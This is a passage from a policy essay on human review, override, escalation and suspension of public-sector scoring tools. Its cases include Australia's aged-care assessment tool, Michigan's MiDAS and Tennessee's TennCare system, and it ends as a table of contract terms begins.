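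The experiments had reassuring results, but the Dutch participants reviewed only three cases, had no queue, and saw the contrary evidence in the same table as the score. Keane's supervisor had forty files and would have had to open the notes to find any contrary evidence. One common form of automation bias is failing to look for more information, and the participants could not make that mistake because the contrary evidence was already in front of them.

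### Does a reviewer make a bad tool look acceptable?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by legitimising faulty tools. An agency whose tool is inaccurate can answer criticism by saying that a person always makes the final decision. Keane's agency, for example, could truthfully say that an official had approved every level. Such a reply weakens the criticism without improving the tool, and the reviewer may end up in a moral crumple zone.

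Defenders of human review reply that most of it fails because agencies design it badly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) accepts much of Green's diagnosis. It considers many common assumptions about oversight far too optimistic and warns that relying on them can harm people, but it also recommends practical ways to improve oversight. Grimon and Mills provide some of the best evidence for the defenders' view. The teams they studied had information the model lacked, training with worked examples, and colleagues to argue with.

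The wider evidence is less favourable. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where the people alone were better than the AI. A team that has just heard a detailed allegation may well be better than the AI, but a supervisor who sees only a name and a level is unlikely to be.

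Design can therefore answer Green's first argument in some settings, but not his second. An official could cite the 21 percent fall in injuries to defend any tool with human reviewers, even if they work alone and in a hurry. Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, and submit both for public approval. Requiring public approval for every tool would be slow, and a small county might give up on useful ones. But requiring evidence seems right, because a good result with one score in one county doesn't show how other reviewers will do with a different tool.

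### What the law counts as human involvement

In Europe a claimant's rights can depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under guidance from European regulators, an agency cannot avoid the rule just by having somebody click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Keane's supervisor, who could not change levels and had not read the notes, would meet neither standard.

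The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the woman could have been unable to hold either firm accountable, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

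The case was about credit, but if courts apply the same reasoning to social services, they will ask how much the score determined the result, not only whether someone signed. By that standard, the teams in Douglas County were clearly making their own decisions, and Keane's supervisor was not. Many real arrangements fall between these two. If caseworkers follow a tool's result 95 percent of the time, they may be deferring to it, or the tool may be right that often. The agency can't tell which without independently checking a sample of cases.

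The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The act permits many more solely automated decisions than before, as long as people receive information about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. It keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, which almost every care assessment does. A British agency with a tool like Keane's would therefore have a strong reason to describe its reviewers as meaningfully involved, and claimants' lawyers would have just as much reason to ask how long each review took.

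The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and sets conditions for human oversight in advance. It treats as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. A score for choosing which families to investigate fits that description less obviously. The European Commission publishes the amended text of the act, in which three articles matter most for reviewers:

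- Under *Article 14*, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias.
- Under *Article 26*, the agency must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and tell claimants that it is using one.
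- Under *Article 27*, a public body must assess the risks to fundamental rights before first using the system, describe how human oversight will work and notify the supervising authority of the results. The act's *Recital 96* explains that this duty extends to private organisations that provide public services, including social services.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which the law firm Cuatrecasas calls a significant postponement in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems already in use before the new date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly in the meantime. The regulation also softened a general duty to make staff literate in AI. Agencies must now support their learning but need not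 guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation did not change the duty to choose competent overseers.

The conditions in Article 26 are close to what a reviewer would need to be held accountable fairly, but they are vague on the most important points. "Necessary support" could allow a workload of twelve files a day or forty, and the article leaves agencies free to organise their own resources. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement. An inspector can check that the training slides mention it, but can rarely tell from a single approval whether it affected the reviewer. None of the three articles expressly requires an agency to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

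### What 667 hours of review can achieve

In an invented example, an agency's tool sets 10,000 care levels a year, and 800 of them (8 percent) are wrong. The agency can review 2,000 of the 10,000. When reviewers see a wrong level, they correct it half the time. They also change 3 percent of the correct levels they see to wrong ones. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 reviews take about 667 hours, or roughly four months' work for one person.

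If the agency chooses the 2,000 files at random, they will contain about 160 errors and 1,840 correct levels. Reviewers fix 80 errors and make about 55 new ones, so four months' work leaves the agency with only 25 fewer errors. If the agency instead chooses the files where the tool is most likely to fail, and these contain half of all the errors, reviewers see 400 errors, fix 200 and make 48 new ones. This removes 152 errors in the same four months.

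| Files reviewed | Errors among them | Errors fixed | New errors | Wrong levels left | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 160 | 80 | 55 | 775 | 667 |
| All 10,000 | 800 | 400 | 276 | 676 | 3,333 |
| 2,000 most likely to be wrong | 400 | 200 | 48 | 648 | 667 |

In this case, reviewing every file achieves less than reviewing a well-chosen fifth of them. Full review takes five times as long and gives reviewers thousands more correct levels that they might change to wrong ones.

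The general rule is simple. If *p* is the share of reviewed levels that are wrong, *f* the share of those errors that reviewers fix and *s* the share of correct levels that they spoil, review reduces the number of errors only when:

*f* × *p* > *s* × (1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > *s* / (*f* + *s*)

With the figures above, the threshold is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7 percent. If the supplier improved the tool until only 5 percent of levels were wrong, reviewers checking 2,000 random cases would fix 50 errors and make 57. As the tool improves, reviewers must therefore be more careful if they are to fix more errors than they make.

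This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but some are worse than others. A reviewer who wrongly raises someone's level costs the agency some money, whereas Keane broke her hip after nobody raised hers. An agency might reasonably accept several levels that are too high to prevent one that is too low, like hers, so it should count mistakes in each direction separately. Reviewers may also behave differently when they know a file is risky, and might catch more errors or start seeing errors where there are none.

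To target reviews, an organisation needs to know where the tool fails. The supplier had warned about changeable conditions, so Parkinson's disease should have been enough to select Keane's file for review. Other useful signs would be notes that mention falls, a sharp drop since the previous year, or a caseworker's comment that the level looks wrong.

The agency should still choose some files at random, because targeted review can't reveal errors that nobody expected. Suppose it reserves 200 of the 2,000 places for this. Those files need a more thorough check, such as a second home visit, because ordinary reviewers miss half of the errors. If the second visits found 16 errors, the agency could estimate that between about 4 and 12 percent of all levels were wrong. Repeating the exercise every year would improve this rough estimate.

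### What the agency must supply and measure

Many agencies could easily count how often reviewers change a result, but this figure is a poor measure of the quality of their review. In the random review above, reviewers changed about 135 levels, just under 7 percent. Another team could change 135 levels and get nearly all of them wrong. A very low figure could come from an excellent tool or from reviewers who approve everything.

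To measure the quality of review, an agency needs cases where it knows the right answer. It can mix test files into the ordinary queue, some with known errors and some correct, and ask a second reviewer to judge some cases without seeing the tool's result. It should also record how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened the notes. Reviewers should know that the agency does this, even if they can't tell which files are tests.

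One reviewer's results need careful interpretation. If reviewers normally catch half of the planted errors, someone who catches 8 out of 20 may just have been unlucky, but someone who catches only 2 almost certainly was not, and should have to explain why. If nearly everybody misses the same error, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the training or the number of files, which are the head of operations' responsibility.

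Before the agency blames anybody, it also has to provide what a competent reviewer would need. She needs evidence that the tool did not use, if possible on the same screen as the result, and a way to call the caseworker or the client. She needs to know what information the tool uses and which groups it tends to be wrong about, so she does not have to guess as the teams in Douglas County did. She also needs enough time to review each file.

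Suppose Keane's supervisor had been free to change levels and had only twelve files that day, with the notes already open and a warning about Parkinson's on the screen. Suppose also that her colleagues caught this kind of error in 15 of 20 test files, and that she approved Keane's level after 40 seconds. The agency could then fairly hold her to account for missing the error.

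## Override, escalation and stopping a system

Keane's supervisor could not have raised her level even if she had opened the notes, because the agency's rules forbade it. To correct wrong results, an agency has to give people three separate powers. An override replaces the system's result with a person's decision in one case. Escalation passes a doubtful case, or a suspected fault in the system, to someone with more authority. Suspension takes the system out of use, for one group of people or for everyone, until somebody has good reason to restart it.

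These powers belong with different people because mistakes in using them do very different amounts of harm. A supervisor who wrongly raises Keane's level wastes a few hours of care a week, while an agency head who wrongly suspends the tool may leave thousands of applicants waiting. Escalation connects the two powers. A caseworker who sees one odd level can't tell whether it is a single mistake or one of hundreds, but a programme head who receives all such reports can count them.

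Australia's home-care system has operated with very little of the first power, and the government is now adding a narrow form of the second.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets a level

On 1 November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) began determining how much government-funded home care older Australians receive. An assessor, often a contractor's employee, interviews the person and records the answers. The assessor can also use up to 11 clinically validated questionnaires on topics such as mobility, memory and depression. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding classification or finds the person ineligible. A separate algorithm sets the priority category.

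Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the classification:

1. what the person can and cannot do
2. how well the person's current help meets those needs
3. "compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help

The Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers of the classification algorithm. The third consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight. An official acknowledged in an October 2025 email that the rules do not contain these equations, but maintained that the algorithm was not a black box because independent experts could examine it. A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman called it a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override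 for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible. Anyone who has the equations can follow them, but the department did not publish information about the algorithm until 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman was not sure that outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

The department says it based the algorithm on 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial, while David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a statement from an opposition MP, says there was no trial. They disagree partly about what counts as a trial. The 2023 exercise tested the questions and collected data. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data for the department, mainly assessed whether the data could support a system that would operate alongside funding decisions without determining them. It advised that such systems should run for a period before affecting anyone's funding,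 and it did not examine whether this one could replace a human decision-maker. The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm, but revising it does not test whether people received the right amount of care.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies compare the tool's results with the services people went on to need. It also argues that the error rates of the 11 questionnaires compound when the tool combines them. That is less certain, because errors in different questionnaires can partly cancel out, and nobody can tell whether they do without outcome studies.

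### How assessors lost the override

Officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024, about 18 months before the tool's launch. Early guidance nevertheless promised assessors an override, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Department staff were still settling their explanation in mid-October 2025, and the revised manual came out on 31 October, the day before the tool went live. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026).

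The manual lets staff override the tool when they recommend a place in a residential home or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. If they recommend ongoing home support, they must accept the classification. The override button still appears on the screen in these cases, and the software prompts anyone who presses it for a reason. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor the button's use there and raise inappropriate overrides with them as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

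Whether the law required this is disputed. The department argues that section 81-10 of the rules, which sets the criteria for each classification, leaves no room for a different one. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section does not mention overrides. Scarr sits on the committee that examined the rules and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would prohibit overrides. The department's reading is still plausible. A rule that states exactly who gets each level can exclude discretion without using the word, and the Ombudsman also found that current law gives assessors no authority to replace a result. But senators could easily have read the section without realising that it would end assessors' power to disagree.

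The older person can also request a review within 28 days of receiving the decision. The assessment delegate, the official who issues the decision, can request correction of an error within 42 days. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that by July 2026 delegates could also return a completed assessment to the assessor if they noticed mistakes. These routes let staff correct the answers, but they do not help when every answer is accurate and the level is still too low.

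The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared a reply for anyone who asked how it knew the algorithm would get the level right. The reply cited the 2023 data, the department's plans to monitor results and the "critical role" of assessors in completing the tool well. With so many assessors and such a long form, poor answers must explain some wrong results, but they do not adequately explain the problem as a whole. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. The government would probably not have needed a new pathway if more careful data entry could have solved that problem.

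Revisiting a random sample of homes and asking a clinician for an opinion of each level would show how many wrong levels come from the answers and how many from the questions or the formula.

### The department's case for uniform results

The department makes a serious argument that people with similar needs should get similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Aged-care money is limited, so when an assessor in one town is generous, people assessed by a strict one in another get fewer hours of care. Overrides would probably also favour families who know how to argue. A consistent error is easier to find and fix than thousands of individual ones, since correcting one formula can correct every case it affected.

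Speed also matters. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, said in October 2026 that the median wait for an assessment had fallen to under a month from as long as ten months, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). His comparison sets a typical wait now against one of the longest waits before. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), gives a fairer starting point, an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals in October 2025. The improvement from that figure is much smaller, though still welcome to people waiting for an assessment.

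The argument for uniformity is flawed because a tool can apply the same formula to everyone and still misjudge their needs. If the questions miss something, as Keane's questionnaire missed her needs at night, everyone with the same problem will get too little, because the tool treats them like people who need less.

Uniform rules can also lead assessors to exercise discretion where nobody can see it. Assessors can still change what goes into the system, as Liao notes, so one who thinks a level is too low may be tempted to adjust the answers. Ticking "needs help to walk" for a client who walked without difficulty, for example, creates a false record that the department may later use to improve the algorithm. This is the worst of the available arrangements for accountability because it hides the assessor's decision, whereas an override records a name and a reason that an auditor can check.

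Allowing assessors to override the tool, with each override recorded, would preserve much of the consistency the department wants. If most assessors change 5 of every 100 levels and one changes 30, a manager can send somebody to repeat a few of that assessor's visits. The errors that reviewers introduce are a reason to limit overrides and check a sample of them, but not to prohibit them when the assessor can point to evidence the tool did not use.

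### The Senate bill and its price

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill jointly sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock that would restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Only the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result that understates a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. It would also require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since the launch a right to reassessment if they believe their result was wrong. To become law, the bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

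Rae said that the bill would cost between 6 and 11 billion Australian dollars and lengthen waits by around five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated, and they are hard to reconcile with Rae's statement the same day that the tool failed only a "small number of people". If raising someone's care by one level costs $8,000 a year (an invented but realistic figure), $6 billion would pay for 750,000 years of care at the higher level. The estimate is plausible only if assessors would raise levels for a large share of applicants every year.

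Allowing assessors to raise the level set by the tool, but not lower it, will probably increase spending, because they have just met the client and don't manage the budget. The government could have estimated the increase with a trial in a few regions, in which assessors recorded the level they would have chosen and the department compared it with the tool's.

### What the review figures can show

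People made 989 requests for review in the tool's first five months, or almost 200 a month, compared with 170 in the previous financial year, or about 14 a month. The new rules and the publicity probably account for some of the increase, since people are more likely to challenge a decision after reading that an algorithm made it. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests, and Liao gives the outcomes for all but 65 of those.

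| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not reported | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers reached a reported decision on the merits in 224 cases, affirming 92 results and changing 132 (59 percent). People who ask for a review mostly have a reason to think something went wrong, and those with a satisfactory level don't ask, so this rate does not show that the algorithm is wrong more often than it is right.

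The same 132 cases are poor evidence that the tool works well. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year, or roughly 208,000 in five months, so reviewers changed about 6 results in every 10,000. That low rate could understate the tool's errors because many older people are too ill or tired to complain or don't know that they can, 383 requests were still undecided, and some of the 215 people who withdrew may have given up.

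Even a perfect record of reviews would not measure the algorithm's errors. A reviewer may change a level because an assessor made a mistake or because the person has since become more ill. Reviewers bound by the same classification rule may also uphold a level that every clinician would think too low, as long as the assessment answers were accurate. Still, the 59 percent figure shows that a challenge is often worth making and that the department should find out why so many succeed. Second assessments of a random sample of people would come much closer to measuring the error rate.

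Aged Care Insite reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These can help find faults but cannot show how common the faults are. Providers also have a financial interest, because they earn more when clients have larger budgets.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the route from January

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. On 26 October, the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment, and the tool had produced unfair outcomes and damaged public confidence. The department had also failed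 to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on the Robodebt scheme. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and the other for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. The report is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm. It is still strong evidence about the safeguards, because an investigator does not need to know how many errors there were to establish that nobody had the power to correct them.

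The most important of the ten recommendations was for a law allowing assessment delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The government accepted six recommendations but not this one, which the department "noted". Rae said the department had accepted the others at least in principle, and that the investigators had written the report before some changes took effect. He also said there had always been human oversight because a person carries out every assessment. However, that person oversees the information entered into the tool, while the Ombudsman was concerned with the tool's results.

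The government's alternative is an escalation route, which parliament approved in October and is due to start on 11 January 2027. If an assessor advises that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions, a delegate in the department can agree and allow what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". He had originally proposed sending such cases to the department's secretary, its top civil servant, who would have had little time to read them.

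Rae is right that escalation and override are "importantly different". Under escalation a small central group makes the decisions, so similar cases are more likely to get similar answers, but cases have to queue. If assessors escalate 1 percent of half a million assessments a year, the department will receive about 96 cases a week. At three hours each, those would occupy about eight full-time staff. Escalating 5 percent would require about 41. A department that has only eight staff for this work will be tempted to define "complex" narrowly, and someone like Keane, who has a common illness that is difficult only because of its timing, may not qualify.

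The Older Persons Advocacy Network, a national advocacy body, called the route sensible but wanted more detail, including how people could appeal. It also wanted the route to account for changes in a person's circumstances after the assessment. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027. If the new route records every case in which an assessor thought the tool unsuitable, and the delegate's decision, the reviewers will have their first systematic evidence of where the tool fails.

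### A warning inside the Dutch benefits office

A good escalation route must also carry warnings about the agency's own conduct, which managers are much less eager to receive. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority's benefits office demanded large repayments from thousands of parents it had wrongly accused of fraud. In some cases, without relying on its risk model, the office stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used.

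In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal specialist in the office, wrote a memo about one such group of around 300 families. She concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly and recommended that it compensate them. The office's managers received the memo but did not follow her advice. By her account, they then sidelined her. These families received compensation only from late 2019. Parliament did not see the memo until October 2020, three months before the government resigned. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

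Her memo shows that escalation can fail even when a qualified person identifies the problem, puts it in writing, sends it to people who can act and proposes a remedy. Her managers could leave the advice unanswered, and they were responsible for the operation she was criticising. The memo would have been much harder to ignore if it had also gone to an outside auditor and the managers had been required to accept or reject it in writing by a set date. Because it was about officials' decisions and not the risk model, the memo does not show that an algorithm had gone wrong unnoticed.

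### Amsterdam ends a pilot

Amsterdam's city government stopped its Smart Check model before it came into routine use. The model scored welfare applications and selected some for investigation, a task caseworkers had previously done. A joint 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw found that the city had consulted experts, tested for bias and listened to a council of welfare recipients, most of whom opposed the idea.

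An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in tests. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed it. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about half a million euros.

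The city had judged the model by whether it treated groups fairly, found problems better than caseworkers did and spared people needless investigations. The comparison with caseworkers was especially valuable because, without it, officials could have kept adjusting the weights after each disappointing result, hoping the next version would be fair. Caseworkers were also still doing the job, so the city could return to the old method immediately. Their selections may have been biased too, and ending the pilot did not address that.

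Stopping a system is much harder once an agency depends on it. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office, and switching off the Integrated Assessment Tool without a replacement would make that queue longer. But an agency can usually restrict a system's use without ending it entirely. It can stop using the tool for one group, or keep using it for new applicants but not to reduce the care anyone already receives.

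Delay can also cause harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) found that the automated system that enforces jobseekers' obligations did not reflect a change in the law. It recommended that the responsible agencies find and correct automation errors quickly, because such errors can affect many people, and both agencies accepted this. An agency can realistically act quickly only if someone has decided beforehand who can stop the system and what will replace it.

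### A workable rule

An agency like Keane's could adopt the following rule. The time limits are suggestions for home care, and an agency should adjust them to its own work.

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | Answer due | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one result | Supervisor | The caseworker names evidence that the tool did not use or that contradicts the level | Two working days | The caseworker's proposed level applies for now, and the case goes to the programme head |
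| Escalate a case | Programme head, with a clinician | The supervisor is unsure, or the level has fallen by two or more without a recovery | Five working days; one if the person is in danger | The higher of the disputed levels applies until somebody decides |
| Escalate a suspected fault | Programme head, with a copy to internal audit | Several similar cases, or a supplier's warning | Ten working days, in writing | The affected group leaves the tool, and the agency head is told |
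| Suspend the system | Programme head for one group; agency head for everyone | A limit fixed before launch, or a rule that the agency's lawyer considers unlawful | One working day | Reductions in care stop until the agency head decides |

The last column matters most because a busy manager can reject every escalation by doing nothing if the tool's result stands until someone answers. If the default favours the client instead, the manager has a reason to answer. This requires only a modest amount of extra care. Suppose an agency sets 10,000 care levels a year, staff escalate 300 of them, and 30 go unanswered for three weeks longer than they should. If each of those 30 people receives two extra hours a week, the agency would provide 180 hours of care that some of them may not have needed. It should not try to recover the cost afterwards, since a frail person who fears a bill may refuse the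 help.

The default response to an unanswered doubt about a score has to differ between services. In a fraud investigation, payments should continue until someone answers the doubt. In child protection, neither investigating nor closing the case is a safe default, so the team should decide without the score and a senior colleague should read the file that day.

Investigating a possible fault should require much less evidence than suspending the system. Suppose supervisors normally raise 4 percent of levels, but raise 3 out of 20 for people with one illness. Chance alone would produce 3 or more about 4 percent of the time, so an agency that monitors 30 illnesses should expect one or two to reach that figure even if nothing is wrong. That result justifies reviewing the files but not stopping the tool. If supervisors raise 18 levels out of 120, when they would normally raise about 5, chance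 is no longer a reasonable explanation. The programme head should then stop using the tool for that group and assess its members by hand.

Whoever has the authority to suspend the system should be able to do so on incomplete evidence, but restarting it should require a signature and a written reason. Otherwise the agency may quietly restart it after a week because the backlog of cases has grown. The agency also needs to rehearse its fallback so that staff still know how to assess people by hand.

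An escalation rule has to protect the person who raises the problem. She should get a dated receipt and a written answer, and be able to go to internal audit if her manager is part of the problem. Once she has escalated a case with the relevant facts, the person who receives it should be responsible for what happens next. She remains responsible for the accuracy of what she recorded, but not for a result she has formally disputed.

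Managers should not count escalations against an assessor or her employer. Being penalised is a particular concern where contractors do the assessments, since an assessor may worry that the agency will raise her disagreement with the tool as a contract problem with her employer. The agency can still check quality by sampling an assessor's escalations, including those it refused, and asking a clinician who doesn't know the outcome whether they were reasonable. An assessor who is often wrong needs training, and one who never escalates in a year of difficult cases may need it too.

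Under this rule, Keane's caseworker would have disputed level 3 on the day of the visit and cited the two falls at night. The supervisor, with forty files to clear, might well have missed the two-day limit. In that case, the caseworker's higher level would have applied by the end of that week, more than a month before the night Keane fell.

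## Suppliers and contracts

An agency that buys its tool could adopt all these rules and still be unable to say why Ruth Keane got level 3. The supplier knows how the formula works, which groups it fails and what the last update changed. The agency has the legal power to set her level, and its officials have to answer to her, the ombudsman and the courts. The contract largely determines how much of the supplier's knowledge reaches those officials.

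An agency cannot hand over its legal duty to decide. In the United States, for example, each state must designate a single agency to run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and hiring a software company does not change which agency that is. An agency can share the work around the decision with a supplier, which can test the system, repair it and pay part of the cost when it fails. Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that the public may hold an agency less responsible for a tool it has bought, but in Michigan and Tennessee, which both relied on contractors' software, the state had to answer in court for the resulting decisions.

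### How MiDAS produced accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the MiDAS software with private contractors in 2011. It wanted MiDAS to settle as much of each claim as possible without staff, according to Justia's case summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS identified fraud with logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules. It recorded a finding of fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers.

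People fail to return questionnaires for many reasons, such as moving house or never receiving them. The agency demanded more than $8,000 from Teddy Broe, who told it he had not received its earlier messages. A caseworker who got no reply could have telephoned. The rule was simple enough that anyone, including the agency, could have seen what was wrong with it before launch without access to secret code.

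The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It concluded that about 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of the 22,589 that involved staff. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure how much they helped. The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

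The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how this affected one man. Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested through its website before the deadline, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. When officials examined what he had sent them, they found that he had been eligible and had hidden nothing. In September they declared the accusation void, and the agency returned his money.

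### Who paid in Michigan

Bauserman, Broe and a third claimant, Karl Williams, sued the agency in 2015 on behalf of everyone in their position. They argued that it had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. For the first four years the parties fought mainly over whether the claimants had sued in time. In 2019 the court held that the deadline ran from when a person first lost money. Bauserman and Broe could therefore continue, but Williams could not. The ruling also limited the case to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022). MiDAS had been producing fraud findings for well over a year by then. A short deadline is particularly hard on people who do not know software made the decision, because each of them may think the mistake is theirs alone.

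In July 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. It also held that the state can be liable for its agents' actions even when they are not following an official policy. Two dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third objected to the new test and would have refused damages in this case under an older one. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the allegations were true. Three months later the state agreed to settle for $20 million, which came from public money because the contractors were not defendants.

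Patti Jo Cahoo and three other claimants sued nineteen members of the agency's staff and three contractors involved with the software: SAS Institute, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. In June 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). American officials are personally liable for violating someone's constitutional rights only if the law was clearly established when they acted, and the claimants had not shown that any such law forbade these procedures. One of the three judges dissented in part. The court also refused to let another claimant join the case because she had applied too late. It did not decide whether the contractors had done anything wrong.

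The requirement for clearly established law makes personal liability a weak safeguard against new technology. Few courts will have ruled on a procedure that no agency has used before, so the first officials to automate something have a good chance of escaping liability. Suing a supplier is also difficult, because the company can say it built what the agency ordered. An agency that wants its supplier to share the cost of a failure would be unwise to rely on the courts for this afterwards.

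### Tennessee's eligibility system

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. The consultancy Deloitte designed and built the programme's eligibility system, TEDS, and still maintains it. TEDS applies coded rules to decide who qualifies, often overnight and without human involvement. The systems it replaced in 2019 could not make decisions automatically.

Some people qualify for TennCare because they used to receive a federal disability payment. *A.M.C. v. Smith* (US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024) describes how, for months, TEDS did not reliably load the markers that should have prompted a check for this kind of eligibility. Staff could find the markers by hand but did not always look, so the system treated some disabled people as having too much income when they were still entitled to cover.

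A different fault arose while TennCare was moving records into TEDS. DiJuana Davis's family shared a case number with another family in the old system, and TennCare merged their records. It then sent her letters to the wrong address, got no reply and ended cover for her and her five children. She could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way of knowing which other families it had mixed up, and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

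Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 on-time appeals about ending or renewing cover. It resolved 74,629 of them, or 84 percent, in the person's favour without a hearing. Like Australia's review figures, this is not an error rate, and some people may have won just by sending a missing document. But an organisation that concedes five out of six appeals has a strong reason to look for a common cause. Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* reports that the judge said TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before it fixed system-wide errors.

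In August 2024 the court ruled that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act, although the claimants lost on several other points. A month later the US District Court (2024) clarified that this was not yet a final judgment, which left room for mediation before anyone could appeal. The claimants asked for changes rather than damages and sued only TennCare's director, in his official capacity.

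The court therefore did not have to divide the fault between Deloitte and the state, which would have been difficult. TennCare's director of member services, Kimberly Hagan, had the final say over the design of TEDS and still decides on its updates. If she approved a faulty rule and Deloitte coded it correctly, the state is at fault. Deloitte is at least partly at fault if it coded a sound rule badly, although TennCare should have tested the code. Nobody can tell these cases apart years later without a record of who asked for each rule and who checked it.

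### Terms that keep an agency in charge

A contract can require such a record. The table lists eight terms a care agency could ask for and the failure each would help prevent. The time limits are suggestions.

| Term | What the agency should get | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
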